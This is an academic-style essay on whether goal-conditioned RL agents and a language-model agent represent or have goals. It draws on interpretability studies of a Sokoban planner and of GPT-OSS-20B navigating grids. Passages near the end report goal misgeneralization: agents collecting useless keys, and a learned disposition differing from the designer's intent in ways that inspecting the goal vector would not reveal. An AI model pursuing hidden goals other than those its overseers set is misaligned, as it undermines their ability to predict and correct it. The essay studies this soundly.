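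In a devaluation test, the rat sees the same maze as before, and only the worth of the water has changed. Goal-conditioned agents seem to pass a similar test, since a well-trained agent changes course at once when its input changes from C to B. But the goal input is itself a cue, and a network could in principle store a separate habit for every cue. A fairer test would keep C as the input and make C worthless. The agent would still go to C, because it does not represent C's worth separately from the command.

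Forward-backward representations come closer to passing this test. If B and D are both rewarded, the task vector is a sum of their embeddings. If D is no longer rewarded, removing its embedding from the sum gives a vector that selects a policy for B alone without further training, although someone outside the agent still has to remove it.

A factorized agent does worse on the contingency test. Suppose a new passage opens on the loop from A directly to D. An agent that stores transitions and searches through them can use the passage after taking it once. A critic's estimate of the distance from A to D stays at three steps until further training changes its weights. So although a factorized agent adapts immediately to a new destination, it adapts slowly to changes in the environment, and in this respect its knowledge resembles a habit.

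A contrastive critic's stored score counts fairly literally as a prediction, because the ideal score comes from the probability of being at g later. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model counterfactual outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency. A contrastive critic has this ability in a limited form. It can compare the action the agent takes with alternatives by how likely each is to lead to g, but it can't predict what else would happen on the way.

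The philosopher Patrick Butlin draws a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023). He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward with a model of the environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The Rubik's Cube solver searches forward a little, since it works out where every legal move leads before choosing one, whereas an actor that maps a state and a goal directly to an action need not search at all.

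### What makes an outcome favoured

The geometry itself does not favour any outcome. An agent could use the same critic to reach C or D, or even use ψ(C) to avoid C by taking the action with the lowest score. The preference for C therefore comes from the rule that picks high-scoring actions, or from the training that built a preference for high scores into the actor.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks when such a preference amounts to a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and the image classifier AlexNet has the function of labelling pictures, but neither pursues anything. On Butlin's account, a system has goals if it produces outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to their instrumental value. The learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.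 AlexNet does not meet the first condition because its labels don't affect which pictures it receives next.

A contrastive agent that gathers its own experience fits this account well. Its critic learns which states follow which actions, and its actor learns to choose actions for the states they lead to. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset is harder to classify. It learns from recorded consequences, but its own outputs never affect its inputs during training. Butlin says a language-producing system would need such feedback before it could choose one output for the sake of later ones. Butlin also excludes systems that learn by supervision to mimic a reinforcement learner, even if they behave identically to it.

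Butlin's minimal account separates agents from things that merely have functions. Butlin says it isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or goal-directed as opposed to habitual behavior, so an agent could satisfy it and still fail premise 3.

### Five hard cases

These criteria agree about PlaNet, but they come apart for simpler or stranger systems.

| System | Information about an outcome | Steers behaviour | Predicts outcomes while acting | Favours an outcome |
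|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance table with a rule to move to the nearest state | yes | yes | yes | yes, through the rule |
| Critic with no commanded goal | about every outcome | no | no | no |
| Actor running without its critic | yes | yes | unknown | yes, through training |
| Agent with random goal labels | yes | yes | depends on the agent | yes, through training |
| Agent whose goal changes midway | yes | yes | depends on the agent | a different one after the change |

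Suppose a system consists of a table of the sixteen distances in the one-way loop, a list of what each action does, and a rule to move to whichever state is nearest the goal. It chooses actions by looking up whether they lead to a favoured outcome, so it seems to fully meet the definition of Ngo and colleagues. One response is to accept this and say that planning towards a goal can be very simple. Another is to add a requirement about how the system got its table. On Butlin's view, a planner that a programmer has supplied with a complete model isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything, but the system would qualify if it had filled in the same table by trial and error. Two systems with identical numbers can then differ in whether they have a goal. That is acceptable if the question is what a system is supposed to do, but it doesn't help predict what the system will do next.

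Without a goal input, a trained critic has information about every outcome but favours none. A running agent's network still needs some vector in place of the goal embedding, however. If that vector is all zeros, an inner-product critic scores every action as 0 and so gives no guidance. A critic that uses straight-line distance instead prefers the action whose embedding is closest to the origin. The agent would then appear to pursue a goal, even though the origin may not correspond to any state. A contrastive agent has similarly explored a whole maze in pursuit of an imaginary goal.

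On the loop, an actor without its critic only has to check whether the current state matches the goal, so it needs no distances or predictions. It has a goal according to Butlin, who holds that a system remains an agent after its learning has stopped, since learning still explains its outputs. It doesn't plan towards that goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense. Harder tasks might force an actor to develop its own predictions. How far this happens in model-free agents, which have no built-in model of the environment, is an important open question according to Ngo and colleagues.

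The agents with random goal codes reached their goals about as often as those with exact distances. This counts against the idea that a goal representation has to be geometric, but it doesn't show that the agents with random codes had no goal representation, since a representation can have an arbitrary form, as words do. Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's syntax, the form in which an agent stores it, from its semantics, which in their main example is an ordering of policies from better to worse. Under this distinction, a random code and a list of distances can have the same meaning.

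An agent can still combine some goals when they are stored as distance lists, but not when they are random labels. Abel and Ho hold that goals characteristically combine with one another. On the loop, the distances to B from A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 3 and 2, and the distances to D are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Taking the smaller number in each position gives 1, 0, 1 and 0, which are the correct distances to "B or D". This method fails for "B and then D", which requires a memory of whether the agent has already visited B. Averaging two behaviours can be even worse. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a big cheese plus a small one on the left, or a big cheese plus a small one on the right. If it averages its two routes, it walks straight ahead and collects neither small cheese.

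*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) tested what happens when an agent's goal changes midway through an episode. The agent was trained on a wide variety of games in a simulated 3D world, XLand, and its goal had never changed within an episode during training. In the test, it had one goal for half the length of a normal episode, then another for a full episode's length. Across 500 tasks with simple goals and inactive co-players, its score on the second goal was almost exactly the same as when the researchers wiped its memory at the moment of the change, so the old goal evidently didn't interfere with the new one.

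The same researchers examined the agent's internal activity over 30,000 episodes and could tell from it whether the agent was in a rewarding state. The agent never received the reward as an input, so it had to infer this from its observations. Some goals offered several alternatives, such as putting a pyramid on one floor or next to a sphere. For these, the researchers could read the status of the alternative the agent was pursuing, but not of all the others. This is modest evidence that the agent tracks a favoured outcome rather than everything in its goal input. XLand's agent doesn't have a factorized critic, so the result can't be applied directly to agents that do.

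### Representing a goal and having one

An agent that loses a goal so easily may never have had one. A commanded goal comes from outside, like the temperature someone sets on a thermostat, and the agent can't refuse or revise it. If the actor has no memory and receives the goal as an input at every step, it doesn't retain the goal between steps. Ngo and colleagues are most interested in broadly-scoped goals, which apply over long periods, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. A vector that a user can read and replace at any moment is close to the opposite of such a goal.

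On the other hand, their definition doesn't mention where a goal comes from, and people get many of their goals from employers, doctors and parents. A taxi driver goes wherever the passenger asks and changes course if the passenger names a new address, but is still trying to reach the current one. The ability to take on a new goal and immediately reorganise behaviour around it is also much of what makes behaviour look goal-directed.

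The taxi driver also aims to earn the fare, and that aim stays the same when the address changes. A trained agent has a rough counterpart in its standing disposition to bring about whatever its goal input specifies. This disposition is learned, stored in the weights, and unchanged when the goal input is swapped. Butlin attributes goals to whole systems based on the feedback that their learning promotes, so on that account the disposition seems a better candidate for the agent's own goal than the vector. The agent's own goal would be to succeed at what it is asked to do, while the state it is currently asked to reach would be a goal it represents.

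On this reading, the standing disposition can differ from what the designer intended even when the goal vector is accurate. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use. A goal-conditioned agent could go wrong in a similar way. If the robot's hand is next to the box in every training goal, the agent might learn to match the hand's position and ignore the box. Its goal vector would still describe the box correctly, so inspecting the vector wouldn't reveal the problem.

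Waypoints are an intermediate case. C-Slerp computes these vectors itself and passes them to its actor, so no user supplies them. But each one is a step toward the commanded goal, and the agent discards it when it replans.

### Agents with no built-in goal vector

In a factorized agent, the designer decides where the goal goes in, whereas researchers studying other agents have to find out whether anything inside them acts as a goal.

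Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on an 8×8 grid. The agent has no explicit model of the game, and its network runs three rounds of computation before every move. The researchers would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

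The researchers first trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict two things from the network's activity at each square, namely the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Across the whole grid, their predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed when the first version wouldn't work. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation, its plans became more accurate.

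They then altered the plans in levels designed to have a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent then solved the level by the long route. The comparison uses vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer of the network | Agent's own path | Random vectors | Path of a box | Random vectors |
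|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the plans steer behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is more qualitative and comes mainly from examples where the agent replaces a poor plan with a better one. The experiment also changed only how the agent reached its goal. In every successful intervention, the agent still put all the boxes on targets, but by a longer route. Nobody located or replaced the goal, which never varied in training and may be spread throughout the weights. In a factorized agent, by contrast, anyone can replace the goal, but there may be no plan to read.

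*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids of up to 15×15 squares. The goal was given in the prompt, so it too was a commanded goal. A small neural network could reconstruct the contents of the grid from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but the most likely positions they showed for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones.

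An agent with an inaccurate map can make bad moves while still pursuing its goal sensibly, so Arghal and colleagues judged each move against the reconstructed map as well as the real grid. Averaged across grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, but the evidence is limited. Slightly more moves, about 87%, were optimal in the real grid than on the reconstructed map. Also, two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so many moves would be optimal by chance even on an inaccurate map.

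The causal evidence is weaker than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing single layers at the positions where they had read the maps had no effect. By Harding's criteria, they have shown that the activity contains the information, but not yet that the model uses it.

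One of their behavioural tests may be more informative about the model's preferences. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the prompt isn't the only thing that determines which outcomes the model pursues, and even a perfect reading of the commanded goal would not reveal its tendency to move towards keys.

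### The observer's part

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such experiment can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement only shows how well some formal model fits a system. If they're right, whether ψ(g) is a goal depends on the model the observer uses.

Part of their case is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the run doesn't show whether the mouse would still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Factorized agents allow a partial answer, because an experimenter can discover which distinctions an agent makes without first choosing a description of its goal. If the encoder gives two goal inputs the same vector, an agent that receives only the vector can't treat them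 differently. If the vectors differ but swapping them never changes what the agent does, the agent doesn't distinguish between the two goals either.

This does not affect their point about the outside world. A mouse might learn to find cheese by tracking only something yellow. Similarly, if a robot's target box was always red in training, its vectors may not determine whether its goal is the box or the colour. A test with a blue box shows how the robot generalises, but we can't call the result a success or failure without a view about what the goal was.

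They also argue that the same goal can take countless forms inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The mathematics of factorization gives a reason to expect this, since infinitely many pairs of encoders produce exactly the same table of values, so a vector from one agent means nothing in another. But the experiment tests whether a method for reading goals in one network works on others. Bush and colleagues needed to read and alter plans in only one network at a time, and they succeeded.

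Another objection comes from neuroscience. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings from mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than any particular goal, and conclude that an animal needn't represent a goal to reach it. A learned distance also measures progress. If an agent always pursued the same goal, its network could learn the remaining distance from every state without separately representing the destination. Goal-conditioned agents can't do this, because the same state is near one goal and far from another.

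Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is milder than its title suggests. They accept that the measures may be useful and ask researchers to state their assumptions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. This doesn't make the measurement arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the frame, and people who agree on the frame can get the same measurement. Likewise, observers who disagree about whether a robot has a goal can agree about what it does when someone reverses its direction input.

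Whether a C-Slerp waypoint is "internal" depends on whether the system includes the planner. The waypoint is an outside input if the system is the actor alone, but an agent that includes the planner computes the same vector itself.
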